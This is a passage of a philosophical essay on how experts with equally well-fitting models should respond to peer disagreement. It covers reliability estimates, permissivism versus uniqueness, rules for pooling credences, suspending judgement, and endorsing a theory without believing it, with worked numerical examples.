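A and B can't infer r from the equal fit of their models (a Bayes factor of 1), because r describes the experts. Suppose that experts with B's outlook had taken a side in 50 earlier, similar disputes that later evidence settled. If they had been right in 40, A should put r at about 0.8. If they had been right in 25, she should put r at about 0.5 and could keep her credence unchanged.

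A also has to estimate r given what she already knows. If B favours M2 only because his teacher did, and A has already allowed for the teacher's opinion, then B's preference gives her no further evidence for M2.

An r of 0.5 calls A's own odds into question, even though it seems to favour her. If B's leaning is no better than a coin toss and B is A's accuracy-peer, then A's leaning is no better either. Since A leans towards M1, she leans the right way exactly if M1 is true. Her 80% credence in M1 therefore makes her 80% confident that she is right on the kind of question that people like her get right half the time. She could say that she has done better than usual this time, but Elga's horse race was meant to show that a disagreement alone gives her no reason to think so.

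If r is 0.8 for both of them, A's odds of 4 to 1 match her own reliability, but B's leaning cancels hers. If A began at even odds and treated both leanings as evidence, they would cancel for any value of r, because r/(1 − r) multiplied by (1 − r)/r is always 1. A could keep her odds of 4 to 1 if her own reliability were 0.8 and B's were 0.5, but then B would not be her peer.

A can resist this reasoning by rejecting its assumption that she should begin at even odds. Even odds are also a prior, and known equal fit doesn't favour them over any others. She can say that 4 to 1 is her starting point, rather than evidence to be combined with a neutral prior.

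Cocchiaro and Trpin apply the accuracy argument to science. They grant that Ferguson and Giesecke may both have been rational about the fatality rate of COVID-19, but conclude that each was still under pressure to revise, because their disagreement was evidence that one of them was less accurate. They would expect scientists especially to have the kind of priors that Christensen gives Bruno.

That seems a fair expectation, but it doesn't supply a value for r. Cocchiaro and Trpin treat the two men as peers because of their publications, training and similar credentials. But an epidemiologist could have an outstanding general record and hardly any record of estimating a new virus's fatality rate from its first few weeks of data. If such early estimates had usually been little better than guesses, Giesecke should barely have revised his estimate in response to Ferguson's. He should also have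 had little confidence in his own estimate before he heard Ferguson's.

### Trusting one's own standards

Schoenfield's *Permission to Believe* (2014) gives the fullest defence of keeping one's credences. She defines a person's epistemic standards as their way of getting from evidence to belief, which they take to be a good way of reaching the truth. For a Bayesian, these standards are their priors. Schoenfield holds that there is more than one rational set of standards, and that people who rationally disagree on the same evidence have different ones.

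She describes an atheist, Sally, who accepts that theism is just as rational on the evidence. Sally can still defend atheism with the usual arguments, such as the problem of evil or the simplicity of a world without God. Sally knows that other people rationally weigh these considerations differently, but she thinks her way is more likely to lead to the truth. She therefore has a reason to think her belief is more accurate, which Cohen says a person who disagrees with a peer lacks.

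The Brier score illustrates this as well. A, calculating from her credence of 0.58, expects a score of about 0.24 if she keeps it, 0.28 if she moves to 0.40 and 0.37 if she adopts B's 0.22. B, calculating from 0.22, expects about 0.17 for his own credence and 0.30 for A's. Each expects to be the more accurate of the two, and both have calculated correctly. Anyone who uses the Brier score will expect their own credence to be more accurate than any other. Cohen's claim that A has no reason to favour her own credence is therefore true only if she must set that credence aside when she compares the two, as Independence requires.

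Roger White, a defender of uniqueness, objects that permissivism makes a person's beliefs arbitrary. In an example that Schoenfield discusses, White imagines that you can either study the evidence about a claim or take one of two pills at random, one that would make you believe the claim and one that would make you deny it. Studying the evidence is surely the better way to find the truth, but it is hard to see why if the evidence permits both beliefs.

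Schoenfield replies that it depends on what the pills do. A pill that changed your belief without changing your standards might leave you with a belief that your standards count against. A pill that changed your standards might replace them with ones that you now think less likely to lead to the truth. Either way, you have reason to prefer following the evidence to taking a pill. Dogramaci and Horowitz (2016) write in *An Argument for Uniqueness About Evidential Support* that Schoenfield and other permissivists also say that arguments like White's show at most that no single person has two rational views to choose from. A's standards lead her to 0.8, not 0.2, so she isn't choosing between the two as she might choose between pills.

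White could ask why A trusts her standards. Schoenfield admits that A can't defend them without relying on them, but points out that believers in uniqueness, who think only one set of standards is rational, can't show that theirs is the right set without relying on it either. If everyone needed an independent defence of their basic standards, nobody could know very much.

This is a good answer to the demand that A prove her standards reliable before she uses them, but a weaker one to evidence that B's standards are just as reliable. People are entitled to trust their hearing without first testing it, but they should have doubts when someone whose hearing is equally good reports a different word.

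Schoenfield's view also commits A to an odd account of her own accuracy. If A and B have the same evidence and are equally rational, neither their evidence nor their rationality can explain why A is more accurate. Christensen says that A must credit herself with some way of being accurate that goes beyond reasoning well. Schoenfield accepts in a footnote that it is "sheer luck" when a person ends up with the more accurate of several rational sets of standards, and regards this as part of what permissivists have always said. A can coherently think herself lucky, but she has no independent way to check, as a lottery winner does with her ticket. She believes that she has been lucky only because her standards lead her to think that M1 is true.

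A well-known case that Schoenfield discusses gives experts a further reason for caution. G. A. Cohen (not the Cohen who gives the accuracy argument) first described it, from his own life. A philosophy student at Oxford comes to believe that there is a real distinction between sentences that are true because of what they mean and sentences that are true because of how the world is. She then realises that she would have rejected the distinction if she had studied at Harvard. Schoenfield is less sure that this student may keep her belief than that someone with a religious upbringing may keep hers. Standards that people acquire early shape much of what they later think, so their beliefs are likely to fit together. Standards that they pick up at graduate school, where experts often acquire their taste in models, may conflict with others they already had.

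### Must a belief look accurate from a neutral position?

Schoenfield's main argument against the accuracy motive compares two principles. Under both, you set aside your reasoning about a claim and estimate how well that reasoning was likely to go. Rational Independence requires you to become much less confident if, from that position, you see a significant chance that your belief would be irrational, and Truth Independence requires the same if you see a significant chance that it would be false.

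She then imagines a perfectly rational man alone in a cave, thinking through the arguments about God. He comes to believe that God exists, while recognising that someone could rationally reach the opposite conclusion from the same evidence. Once he sets his own reasoning aside, he has no grounds for expecting his conclusion to be true. Under Truth Independence, he must therefore give up his belief, although nobody has disagreed with him. The same would apply to everyone in a case like his, so there would be no such cases. Schoenfield is a permissivist, so she rejects Truth Independence and keeps Rational Independence. She concludes that a disagreement gives you no reason to abandon your belief if you have reason to think that you and your peer are both rational.

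The argument works only for people who know that the evidence permits both conclusions. Someone in the cave who didn't know this could set his reasoning aside and still expect to be right, since he would expect to reason well and think that rational beliefs are usually true. So Truth Independence rules out only cases in which a person rationally holds one conclusion while knowing that the other is also rational. Stewart Cohen, who gives the accuracy argument, wouldn't find that absurd, because he believes that there are no such cases.

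The man in the cave also has no information about how often he or anyone else is right about such things, whereas Bruno has a long record of disputes with Callie. Truth Independence requires that a belief look likely to be true from a neutral position. Bruno's reason to revise depends on a weaker condition, that he has independent evidence that Callie is as accurate as he is. Schoenfield can reject Truth Independence without showing that Bruno may ignore this evidence.

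Titelbaum and Kopec, in *When Rational Reasoners Reason Differently*, agree with her that rational methods can lead people from the same evidence to different conclusions. They imagine a room of people who have the same evidence, reason about it in different ways, and are each right 90% of the time. Suppose you are in the room and everyone is considering a yes-or-no question. After reasoning on your own, you should be 90% confident in your answer. A randomly chosen pill would give you the right answer only half the time, so White is wrong to suggest that if rational people can disagree, reasoning must be no better than taking a pill.

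Now suppose you compare answers with one other person and disagree. Either you are right and she is wrong, or the reverse. If your mistakes are independent of hers, each of these happens 9% of the time (0.9 × 0.1), so you should now be 50% confident in your answer. If you had agreed, you should have been about 99% confident, because you are both right 81% of the time and both wrong only 1% of the time.

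Every expert may have been rational and followed her own method. Yet if they all stayed at 90% after a disagreement, they would be right in only half of the cases where they were that confident. This seems to me a decisive objection to the general claim that experts have no reason to revise when both sides are known to be rational.

Moving to 50% is compatible with trusting your own standards. If they are any good, they require you to take the other person's record seriously, and so to move to 50%. Trusting your own standards leads to steadfastness only when there is no such record, or when the record suggests that the other person isn't a peer. Experts who disagree about priors will often have no such record, and then the example of the room doesn't give A a particular value for r.

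### When the more accurate credence breaks a rule

Christensen identifies a drawback of conciliation that he calls rational toxicity. When someone learns that a peer disagrees, her most rational response can violate an ideal of rationality.

In his simplest example, you are very confident of three premises and correctly see that together they entail a conclusion. A friend who is equally good at logic thinks they don't. If you move to a middling credence in the conclusion but remain very confident of the premises, your credences violate the laws of probability, because a conclusion can't be less probable than the conjunction of premises that entails it.

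One of the two friends must have made a mistake there, so Christensen asks whether the same can happen when the evidence permits more than one credence. He describes two meteorologists, Dinah and Ella, with equally good records for accuracy and for rationality. Dinah's credence in rain tomorrow is 0.4 and Ella's is 0.6, so Dinah moves to about 0.5. But the data permit only credences between 0.35 and 0.45. Ella gave too much weight to simplicity and so underestimated how easily a cold front can change direction in summer. By revising, Dinah has moved out of the permitted range.

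Christensen denies that Ella's forecast simply adds to Dinah's evidence, as another barometer reading would, and makes 0.5 the right response to all of it. Dinah knows that Ella had no data of her own and sometimes blunders, so by the ordinary rules for weighing evidence, the data and Ella's forecast together may strongly suggest that Ella has blundered this time. But Dinah can reach that conclusion only through her own reading of the data, which she has to set aside when she judges the forecast. Ella's forecast casts doubt on how Dinah read the data, which a new barometer reading doesn't usually do.

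A could face the same problem. The data don't favour either model, so the ideal she would violate concerns how plausible M1 was to begin with. Suppose M1's simplicity calls for a credence of at least 0.7, and A moves from 0.8 to 0.5 because she puts r at 0.8. Her new credence gives that simplicity too little weight. This is a real flaw, but she could avoid it only by ignoring good evidence about B's accuracy.

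### Can A know that both credences are rational?

Cohen thinks uniqueness is probably false. He instead defends the weaker principle already mentioned, that nobody can rationally hold one credence while believing that the evidence also permits another. He calls this doxastic uniqueness. Under this principle, 0.8 and 0.2 can both be rational credences in M1, but A can't rationally stay at 0.8 while believing that they both are.

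Cohen argues that recognising another rational credence is enough to undermine your own, even if nobody holds it. When a peer does hold it, that matters only because it confirms that the credence is rational.

Another version of the room casts doubt on this. Suppose ten people are in it and their mistakes are independent. You have reasoned alone and are 90% confident, then learn that at least one of the other nine has reached the opposite answer. If you are right, there is a 61% chance that at least one of them is wrong. If you are wrong, at least one of them is almost certainly right. Your odds should therefore fall from 9 to 1 to about 5.5 to 1, or a credence of about 0.85. But if you learn that one particular colleague, picked in advance, has reached the opposite answer, your credence should fall to 0.5. So knowing that some reliable way of reasoning leads to a different answer should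 lower your confidence much less than learning that a particular peer has reached that answer.

Cohen could reply that people in the room know how reliable everyone is, whereas he has in mind someone who can't tell which of two rational ways of reasoning is more accurate. His principle is more plausible for such a person. But permissivists like Schoenfield deny that A is in that position, because A thinks her own standards are more accurate.

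Christensen denies that conciliationists need doxastic uniqueness, though he doesn't argue that it is false. On his stricter form of Bayesianism, you can regard a prior that gives simplicity more weight than yours does as perfectly rational but less likely to be accurate than yours. You can then hold your own credence while knowing that the alternative is rational, and still have to revise it when an accuracy-peer disagrees. He adds that conciliationists who rely on doxastic uniqueness may find that thesis hard to motivate without full uniqueness.

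Cohen credits Ballantyne and Coffman with arguing independently that the equal weight view doesn't entail uniqueness, but they also object that a principle like his is very counterintuitive. Under such a principle, a palaeobiologist who thinks that the plates of Stegosaurus regulated its temperature must give up that view as soon as she concedes that a colleague's rival explanation is equally reasonable. Schoenfield considers a related response that her opponents could give, that some evidence permits several attitudes but nobody can ever know that they are in such a case. She replies that this undercuts the reasons for being a permissivist, since permissivists usually begin with disputes in which both sides seem plainly reasonable.

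In the known-adequacy condition, "known" refers to knowledge of how well the models fit, not of whether the credences are rational. The condition is therefore compatible with doxastic uniqueness.

Doxastic uniqueness threatens the permissivist's use of the condition to defend A. If A doesn't know that B's credence is rational, she can't rule out that one of them, possibly herself, has a faulty prior. If she does know it, she can't stay at 0.8 under doxastic uniqueness. The calculation with ten people gives the permissivist some grounds for rejecting the principle. But even if the permissivist is right to reject it, A can keep her odds of 4 to 1 only if B's leaning isn't evidence about which model is true, and she can't learn that from how well the models fit.

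## If they revise, what should the new credences be?

Suppose A and B have been right equally often on similar questions, and each decides to revise for that reason. A starts with a credence of 0.58 in the event and B with 0.22. Philosophers often equate the equal weight view with meeting at the midpoint. In *Updating on the Credences of Others*, Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016) think it requires only that the pooled credence would be the same if A and B swapped credences. Several rules satisfy this condition and give different results.

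### Three pooling rules

Linear pooling is the ordinary average of the two credences:

(0.58 + 0.22) / 2 = 0.40

Geometric pooling uses the geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product. For a yes-or-no question, the simplest way to apply it is to turn each credence into odds. A's odds on the event are 0.58/0.42, or about 1.38, and B's are 0.22/0.78, or about 0.28:

pooled odds = √(1.38 × 0.28) ≈ 0.62, a credence of about 0.38

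Multiplicative pooling leaves out the square root:

pooled odds = 1.38 × 0.28 ≈ 0.39, a credence of about 0.28

*Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (Pettigrew 2018) gives weighted versions of the two averages. If A gave her own view three times as much weight as B's, her new credence would be 0.49 under linear pooling and 0.48 under geometric pooling.

Easwaran and colleagues defend the multiplicative rule, which they call Upco (short for "updating on the credences of others"). They derive it from Bayes' theorem by treating a peer's credence as evidence. A reported credence of q has a Bayes factor of q/(1 − q), so a report of 0.5 changes nothing, while B's 0.22 cuts A's odds to about 0.28 of what they were. A moves much further towards B than B does towards A, because her 0.58 was close to even odds. Easwaran and colleagues offer the rule as a shortcut for people who can't work out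 exactly how probable each possible report would be, and accept that it sometimes needs adjusting.

Under this rule, two people who agree can both become more confident than either was before. In an example that Easwaran and colleagues take from Christensen, a doctor has a credence of 0.97 that a certain dosage is correct, and an equally qualified colleague independently arrives at 0.96. Averaging would make the first doctor slightly less confident. Multiplying gives more than 0.998, which seems much more sensible, since both doctors are very unlikely to have made the same mistake. Easwaran and colleagues call this effect synergy. Averaging can't produce it, because an average lies between the numbers being averaged.

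But synergy makes sense only if the second opinion adds evidence, and neither A nor B has any private evidence to add. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, argue that the choice between geometric and multiplicative pooling should depend on whether people's opinions rest on shared or private information. Suppose two experts start at even odds and each sees evidence with a Bayes factor of 16. If they saw different and independent evidence, multiplying their odds gives the right answer, 16 × 16, or 256 to 1. If they saw the same evidence, the odds should be 16 to 1, which is the geometric mean. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) makes a related point about opinions on objective chances, where multiplying in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own.

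Multiplying A's and B's odds would count their shared evidence twice, but this does no harm to their odds on the models, because evidence that fits M1 and M2 equally well has a Bayes factor of 1 between them. Whether they should multiply therefore depends on whether their priors are separate pieces of evidence. Suppose A meets a colleague who also has a credence of 0.8 in M1, or odds of 4 to 1. Multiplying would take them both to odds of 16 to 1, or a credence of 0.94. That could be right if they came to favour M1 separately and people with their outlook have a good record. If they both learned to favour it from the same teacher, they should stay at 0.8.

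### Pooling forecasts or pooling models

A and B could also pool their credences in M1, 0.8 and 0.2, and then calculate the event's probability. All three rules then give 0.5 for M1, because the two credences are equally far from 0.5 on opposite sides, so the event's probability is again 0.40. Multiplicative pooling therefore gives 0.28 if they apply it to their forecasts, 0.40 if to their credences in the models, and about 0.36 if to their credences in the four combinations of a model and an outcome.

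Easwaran and colleagues acknowledge that their rule depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Here, A and B should pool their credences in the models rather than their forecasts, because they agree on what each model implies for the event and disagree only about the models. Multiplying their forecasts can also take them outside the range they both accept. If B pooled forecasts with a colleague who also had 0.22, they would end up at about 0.07, even though both think one of the models is right and neither model gives the event a probability below 0.1.

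The trouble arises partly because the rule treats a forecast of 0.5 as neutral. Easwaran and colleagues discuss a similar problem with friends in Southern California who are planning a day at the beach. They all know that it is sunny there 80% of the time, so a friend who reports a credence of 0.8 tells the others nothing new. The remedy is to treat 0.8 as neutral and measure everyone's evidence relative to it. A and B could likewise treat 0.40 as neutral, since someone who gave M1 and M2 equal credence would forecast 0.40. This would raise their multiplicative result from 0.28 to about 0.37.

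Even when applied to the models, multiplying takes B's confidence at face value. Since B's credence in M2 is 0.8, multiplying amounts to assuming that experts with B's outlook lean towards the true model 80% of the time. If they do so only 60% of the time, A should move from 0.58 to 0.54, as the earlier calculation with B's reliability showed, and moving to 0.40 would be an overreaction.

Bayesian model averaging is the standard way to get a single forecast from several models. You weight each model's forecast by the model's probability after the evidence and add up the results, as A and B have done from the start. When the models fit the evidence equally well, the weights equal the priors, so A and B can both use the method correctly and still disagree. Even weights would give 0.40, but the method provides no reason to choose them.

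Averaging over two models and averaging over two people both give 0.40 here, so they are easy to confuse. Their results differ once the number of experts on each side changes.

| Method | A and B | B and one colleague at 0.22 | A, B and three more experts at 0.22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pooling of forecasts | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Geometric pooling of forecasts | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Multiplicative pooling of forecasts | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
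| Multiplicative pooling of credences in the models | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Averaging the models with even weights | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

When three more experts join B's side, there are still only two models, so averaging the models with even weights still gives 0.40. That would still be reasonable if the newcomers are B's former students and have adopted his taste in models, because their opinions then add nothing to his. If they reached the same view independently and are as reliable as their confidence implies, their agreement is good evidence about M2, and the credence in the event should drop to 0.11. For cases in between, Easwaran and colleagues suggest raising each person's odds to a power. For example, five partly dependent peers who are worth three independent ones would each get a power of 3/5. If the three newcomers are together worth one independent expert, each gets a power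 of 1/3, and the credence in the event is 0.22. Linear pooling of forecasts gives 0.29 in all these cases, because it uses only the number of people and their credences.

The two kinds of averaging also differ when both models may be wrong. Suppose A and B both come to think there is a 25% chance that neither model is right, and that the event would then have a probability of 0.9. If each keeps the same relative confidence in M1 and M2, A's credence in the event rises to 0.66 and B's to 0.39, and the average of the two is about 0.53. The average of the models is still 0.40. Experts can allow for possibilities that none of their models includes, but an average of models leaves these out unless someone adds them and gives them weight. And if A and B are certain that one of the models is right when neither is, averaging won't reveal the mistake, and more data would only shift the weight to whichever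 model fits less badly.

### Order and new evidence

Linear pooling can give different answers depending on the order in which someone meets her peers. Easwaran and colleagues describe someone with a credence of 0.3 who meets one peer at 0.5 and another at 0.8. If she splits the difference with each in turn, she ends up at 0.6 if she meets the peer at 0.5 first, and at 0.525 otherwise. Averaging all three credences at once gives 0.533. Stewart Cohen proposes that she re-average over everyone she has met each time she meets a new peer, but then she has to remember how many people have already influenced each of her opinions. Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025) argue in *Jeffrey Pooling* that the requirement that order not matter favours multiplying credences over averaging them. On their view, a reader who starts at 0.4 and learns that a columnist is at 0.8 should move to about 0.73 rather than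 the average of 0.6.

The result can also depend on whether A and B pool before or after they update on new evidence. If they pool their credences in M1 at 0.5 and then both learn something with a Bayes factor of 4 in favour of M1, they end up at 0.80. If they learn it first, A goes to 0.94 and B to 0.50, and linear pooling then gives 0.72. Geometric pooling gives 0.80 in either order. Multiplying gives 0.80 if they pool first but 0.94 if they both update first, because it then counts the new evidence twice. The order doesn't matter for the evidence A and B already share, but it will under linear pooling and multiplying as soon as they find evidence that favours one model.

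Easwaran and colleagues also object that linear pooling can make independent events look dependent. Suppose two people agree that two coin tosses are independent, but one thinks each coin has a 1/3 chance of landing heads and the other thinks 2/3. If they average their credences over the four possible outcomes and then see the first coin land heads, their credence in heads on the second toss becomes 5/9. If they see the first toss before averaging, it is 1/2.

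Suppose one person's estimate of heads is 1/3 for each of two coins and another's is 2/3, exactly one of them is right about both coins, and you can't tell which. If the first coin lands heads, your credence that the second will too should be 5/9. Heads was twice as likely on the higher estimate, so the weights on the two estimates move from even to 1/3 and 2/3, and (1/3 × 1/3) + (2/3 × 2/3) = 5/9. This is Bayesian model averaging, in which the weights change as evidence comes in. Linear pooling over people gives the wrong answer here because it keeps the weights fixed at one half each. If A and B agree on 0.5 for M1, they should treat it as their new credence and update it in the ordinary way, rather than average their old opinions again later.

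### Does the choice of average matter?

For A and B, the two averages are only 0.02 apart, but the gap can be much larger when one credence is extreme. If one expert's credence is 0.001 and another's is 0.5, linear pooling gives about 0.25 and geometric pooling about 0.03.

The choice between linear and geometric pooling depends partly on how one measures accuracy. Under the Brier score, the linear result of 0.40 beats a random pick of A's or B's forecast by 0.03, whether or not the event happens. The logarithmic score penalises a forecaster by minus the natural logarithm of the credence she gave to what happened. Under that score, the geometric result of 0.38 beats a random pick by 0.07 either way. Pettigrew shows that this pairing holds more generally. Linear pooling goes with squared distance, the measure behind the Brier score, and geometric pooling goes with Kullback–Leibler divergence,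 which is based on logarithms. Roussos (2020), in *Policymaking under scientific uncertainty*, cautiously recommends linear pooling to policymakers, but argues that every pooling method relies on value judgements hidden in the choice of a scoring rule.

Track records don't settle the choice either. According to *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, linear pooling is the most widely used method in fields such as meteorology and economics, and it often beats more sophisticated methods, which tend to overfit past data. The forum post *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts* recommends a geometric mean for experts' overall views, citing two large evaluations in which it beat both the ordinary mean and the median, but it recommends the ordinary mean for models with mutually exclusive assumptions. That is good advice for M1 and M2 if each model is weighted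 by its probability. However, the forecasters in such evaluations often have different information, so a method's success there is weak evidence about how to pool the opinions of people who share all their evidence.

### Ranges of credence

A and B might reasonably think that any single number would be too precise. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew 2024) surveys pooling methods, including the use of imprecise probabilities, which represent an opinion by a set of probabilities instead of one. The simplest version for A and B is the range from 0.22 to 0.58. If they adopt it, both give up the claim to have the right number, without having to treat the midpoint as special.

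Evidence can still change a range of this kind. A Bayes factor of 16 in favour of M1 would narrow it to between 0.58 and 0.69. The problem is that the range depends only on the most extreme credences. Adding any number of experts with credences between 0.22 and 0.58 would leave it unchanged, while adding a single eccentric at 0.01 would stretch it almost to zero, so someone has to decide whose opinions to include.

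A range can also leave the decision unsettled. For example, if the earlier precaution against a loss of 10 units costs 3, the threshold for buying it is a credence of 0.3, and the range includes credences above and below that. A and B then need a further rule, such as preparing for the worst credence in the range. Roussos finds that his doubts about pooling people's opinions also apply to averaging scientific models, such as the hurricane models used in insurance. He therefore turns to what he calls the confidence approach, which uses a series of nested ranges. The higher the stakes, the wider the range of credences across which a decision should be acceptable.

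### Suspending judgement

Richard Feldman holds that people who disagree with their peers on controversial subjects should often suspend judgement, even if they find it hard. Earl Conee reaches a similar conclusion about mature disputes between experts, in which both sides have long known each other's arguments. He argues that once the disagreement is taken into account, neither the details of one side's case nor an overall impression that it is true gives that side an advantage.

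An even split that lasts for years is evidence about the experts' reliability. Easwaran and colleagues point out that if jurors are independent and each is right 80% of the time, a majority of 1,010 to 1,000 is exactly as strong evidence as a unanimous verdict from ten. But about 1,600 of those 2,010 jurors should be on the right side, so a nearly even vote would be overwhelming evidence that they were less reliable than that, or that their votes weren't independent. Similarly, if specialists have long been evenly divided between M1 and M2, their leanings are probably a poor guide to which model is true, and A should be suspicious of her own.

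For people with middling credences, though, suspending judgement may involve no revision. A's credence in the event is 0.58, which hardly amounts to believing it will happen, so she may have been suspending judgement before she heard of B. Feldman's advice to suspend judgement also doesn't settle whether her credence should now be 0.58, 0.40 or something else. The advice makes more difference to someone who began by firmly believing one side.

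That person may object that the advice would leave her with no views of her own on philosophy, politics or religion. Critics call this spineless. Carter, in *On Behalf of Controversial View Agnosticism*, replies that people can give up belief on such matters and still suspect that one side is right. He pictures a student taking a multiple-choice test who has ruled out one or two answers to each question and leans slightly towards one of the rest. She shouldn't believe her answers are right, but she can suspect they are, and she wouldn't be surprised to get some wrong. Carter explains the difference between belief and suspicion by how people weigh two aims, having true views and avoiding false ones. Someone who suspects a claim gives more weight to having true views than someone who believes it, and accepts a higher risk of error.

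Carter applies this to subjects whose experts are split roughly evenly on central questions. A dispute over whether Ernest Shackleton's stranded crew ate more seals or more penguins is too peripheral to cast doubt on the history of Antarctic exploration. But the dispute over whether abstract objects exist is central to metaphysics, so a doctoral student who finds the case for them somewhat stronger should suspect that they exist without believing it. Carter thinks suspicions like hers can do much of what beliefs do for a person's identity, and can guide her when she is forced to act. He doubts that talking about credences would answer the charge of spinelessness, because people who have to give up their convictions will take little comfort in still having credences.

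His answer works less well for people who have fully conciliated. The student taking the test leans towards an answer for reasons that nobody has challenged. If A and B pool their credences in M1 at 0.5, neither has any leaning left, so they have nothing to suspect. If A's credence in the event drops from 0.58 to 0.40, she would even have to suspect that it won't happen, although she previously suspected that it would. Carter's student can keep her suspicion only if the experts' disagreement leaves her own reasons some weight, so she can't give the disagreement the full weight that strict conciliation would require.

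A suspicion is also too coarse for many decisions. It is enough in Carter's example of a forced choice, where someone must act on either a claim or its denial and the only relevant difference is which is more likely to be true. But at a credence of 0.40, A suspects that the event won't happen, and she should still pay 3 units for a precaution that would save her 10 if it did, because the expected saving is 4.

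## Can an expert keep working on a model without keeping the credence?

If A and B pool their credences in M1 at 0.5, A no longer thinks M1 is the likelier model, and she may wonder whether to keep developing it. Philosophers of science have a related worry that if scientists moved towards their colleagues' views whenever they disagreed, the less popular theory, which is sometimes true, might soon have nobody working on it.

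Cocchiaro and Trpin call this conflict the puzzle of scientific disagreement. A scientist who ignores a peer's disagreement seems irrational, but science seems to progress better when some people hold out. They conclude that both pressures are real and that the puzzle may be inescapable.

### Ferguson, Giesecke and the case for holding out

Ferguson and Giesecke disagreed about the fatality rate of COVID-19 and about whether severe lockdown measures, such as closing schools and universities, would make much difference to the number of deaths in the long run. Cocchiaro and Trpin think each man was under pressure to revise.

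In April 2020 Ferguson told an interviewer that most epidemiologists agreed with him, which could have been a good reason to discount Giesecke's opinion. But many of the relevant papers were still preprints that had not been peer reviewed, so it was hard to know what most epidemiologists thought. The ones Ferguson knew may also have shared his background, which would have made their agreement weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions. Even if most epidemiologists did agree with Ferguson, that would not have excused Giesecke.

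The case for holding out comes from the history of science and from models of scientific communities. Joseph Priestley went on defending phlogiston, a substance that burning materials supposedly release, despite strong evidence against it. Many naturalists rejected Darwin's theory until they died. Cocchiaro and Trpin draw on work suggesting that such stubbornness has often helped science by keeping a community from settling on one view too early. They suggest that Ferguson and Giesecke may have helped in this way, since their dispute encouraged different lines of research and helped get two public health strategies tried. But they also quote a review of Sweden's response, which reports that several studies found stricter measures would have significantly reduced the human toll.

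They offer no formula for choosing between the two responses, but they name four factors that matter:

- **Future evidence.** Holding out is more reasonable if new evidence is likely to arrive. Conciliation is more reasonable if the facts are largely settled.
- **The needs of the group.** A complex problem may call for several hypotheses under test at once, which favours holding out.
- **Urgency.** Early in a pandemic either response may be reasonable, depending on how much evidence there is and how soon people must act.
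- **Values.** A scientist may hold fast because she puts caution first, or because she dislikes government intervention. Cocchiaro and Trpin mean this mainly as a description of what scientists do, and leave open whether such values can make holding out epistemically rational.

On balance, they think that Ferguson and Giesecke may well have been rational to hold fast.

The first two factors are good reasons to keep several lines of research going, but poor reasons to keep a credence. Suppose A expects a decisive experiment next year. Her credence in M1 today should equal the average of the credences she might have afterwards, weighted by how likely she thinks each is, so the prospect of the experiment can't justify 0.8 over 0.5. The benefits of the COVID-19 dispute came from research and government policies, neither of which depended on Giesecke's having a particular credence. In *The Mix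 Matters*, Justin, Šešelja and colleagues make the same criticism of earlier arguments for steadfastness. Looking for new evidence is an action, and scientists can do it while suspending judgement.

### Working on a theory without believing it

A scientist can even have good reason to work on the theory she thinks less likely. Suppose nine research teams are working on M1 and none on M2. Each team has a 20% chance of finding decisive evidence for its model if the model is true, independently of the other teams, and no chance if it is false. A runs a tenth team, and her credence in M1 is still 0.8. These are the chances that her team will find decisive evidence that all the others miss:

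working on M1: 0.8 × 0.8⁹ × 0.2 ≈ 0.02

working on M2: 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04

The factor of 0.8⁹ is the chance that the other nine teams all fail even if M1 is true. A would do about twice as much for the field by working on the model she thinks is probably false.

Fleisher's *Rational Endorsement* describes Ellie, an entomologist who studies a brightly coloured moth from Madagascar. Most of her colleagues think that its colours warn predators that it is toxic, and she agrees that this is the more probable explanation. But hardly anyone is working on a newer hypothesis, that the moths use their colours to signal to each other, so she chooses to work on it. She defends it in print and sometimes asserts that it is true. Outside work, she admits that she doesn't believe it.

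Fleisher calls Ellie's attitude endorsement. A researcher who endorses a theory argues for it within her field, feels obliged to defend it, reasons from it and plans her research around it. She sticks with it through objections and contrary evidence, even if they would require her to give up a belief. She must aim to help inquiry go well, and she can't endorse a theory she knows is false, but her credence in it can be low. In *How to Endorse Conciliationism*, Fleisher uses endorsement to answer the objection that conciliationists must abandon their own view because their peers reject it. They can lower their credence in conciliationism and continue to endorse it.

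In *Persistent disagreement*, Elgin prefers to talk about acceptance rather than belief because she thinks people can't choose their beliefs. In her view, telling them to keep or drop a belief is like telling them to be less than six feet tall. She imagines that she has been afraid of frogs since childhood and can't help feeling that they're dangerous. She could still accept that they aren't, and let her toddler wade in a frog pond.

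In Elgin's main example, two palaeontologists disagree about whether the Neanderthals died out or have living descendants. Experts also disagree about the Neanderthals' tools, communities and resistance to disease, so if palaeontologists gave up every disputed claim, they would have very few premises left to reason from. Elgin therefore thinks a field may do better if people on both sides continue to accept their own views, provided that they are expert enough for their opinions to be worth accepting and that the evidence is equivocal. A and B would easily meet the condition about evidence, since a Bayes factor of 1 means that the evidence favours neither side.

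But acceptance doesn't settle what A's credence should be. Elgin allows that people can assess a belief without holding anyone responsible for it, much as they can call the weather miserable. A's credence of 0.8 could be worse than 0.5 even if she can't change it at will. Borge and Lo Guercio, who defend steadfastness in some disputes, point out that a scientist can conciliate in her beliefs and still endorse her hypothesis.

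Christoph Kelp and Igor Douven go further and allow scientists to keep the belief itself. Their *Sustaining a Rational Disagreement* (2010) argues that the history of science favours the view that peers can rationally go on disagreeing. In a later version, which Borge and Lo Guercio summarise, disagreeing peers exchange arguments over several rounds. They may keep their beliefs in the meantime if they commit to engaging critically with the opposing view and to suspending judgement if they can't refute it. This makes it less likely that everyone will overlook the same evidence or discard a good theory too soon.

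The condition about refutation matters a great deal when two models fit equally well, because A can't use the shared evidence to refute B. Both know that it favours neither model. A's permission to keep her belief will therefore end when they finish exchanging arguments, unless she can show that B's prior is unreasonable or new evidence turns up. Borge and Lo Guercio add that Kelp and Douven's reasons concern what is best for inquiry in the long run. Such reasons don't determine which credence A's present evidence supports.

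### What may the expert say in public?

In *Endorsement and Assertion*, Fleisher gives the example of Greger Larson, an evolutionary biologist at Oxford. Larson and his co-authors wrote that genetics and archaeology reveal a dual origin of domestic dogs, and he has defended it in later papers and interviews. When a journalist asked how confident he was, he said "a 7 out of 10" if he was being bold.

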